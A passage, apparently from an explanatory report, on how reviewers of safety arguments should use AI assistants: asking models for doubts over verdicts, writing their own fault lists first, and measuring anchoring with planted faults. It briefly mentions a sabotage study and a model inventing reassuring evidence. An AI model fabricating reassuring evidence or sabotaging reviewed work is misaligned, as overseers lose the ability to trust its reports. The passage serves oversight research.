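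How the reviewer uses the assistant may matter as much as how good it is. The auditors in the sabotage study did poorly even with AI help, but they were asking for a verdict on whether the work was honest. Viger and colleagues suggest asking models for doubts instead. An engineer wastes some time dismissing a doubt the model invented, but may miss a real danger if the model invents reassuring evidence. In separate work on six safety arguments, including the one for CERN, they found that engineers considered a broader range of doubts when a model suggested some.

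Reviewers should write their own list of faults before they see the model's, for the same reason that panel members should write before they talk. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 40% of faults, and a model independently finds 50%. If the reviewer searches first, together they find 70%. If the reviewer reads the model's list first, searches less carefully, and finds only 10% of what the model missed, they find 55%. A company can measure this effect by planting faults that it knows the model overlooks, and checking whether reviewers find fewer of them after reading the model's list.
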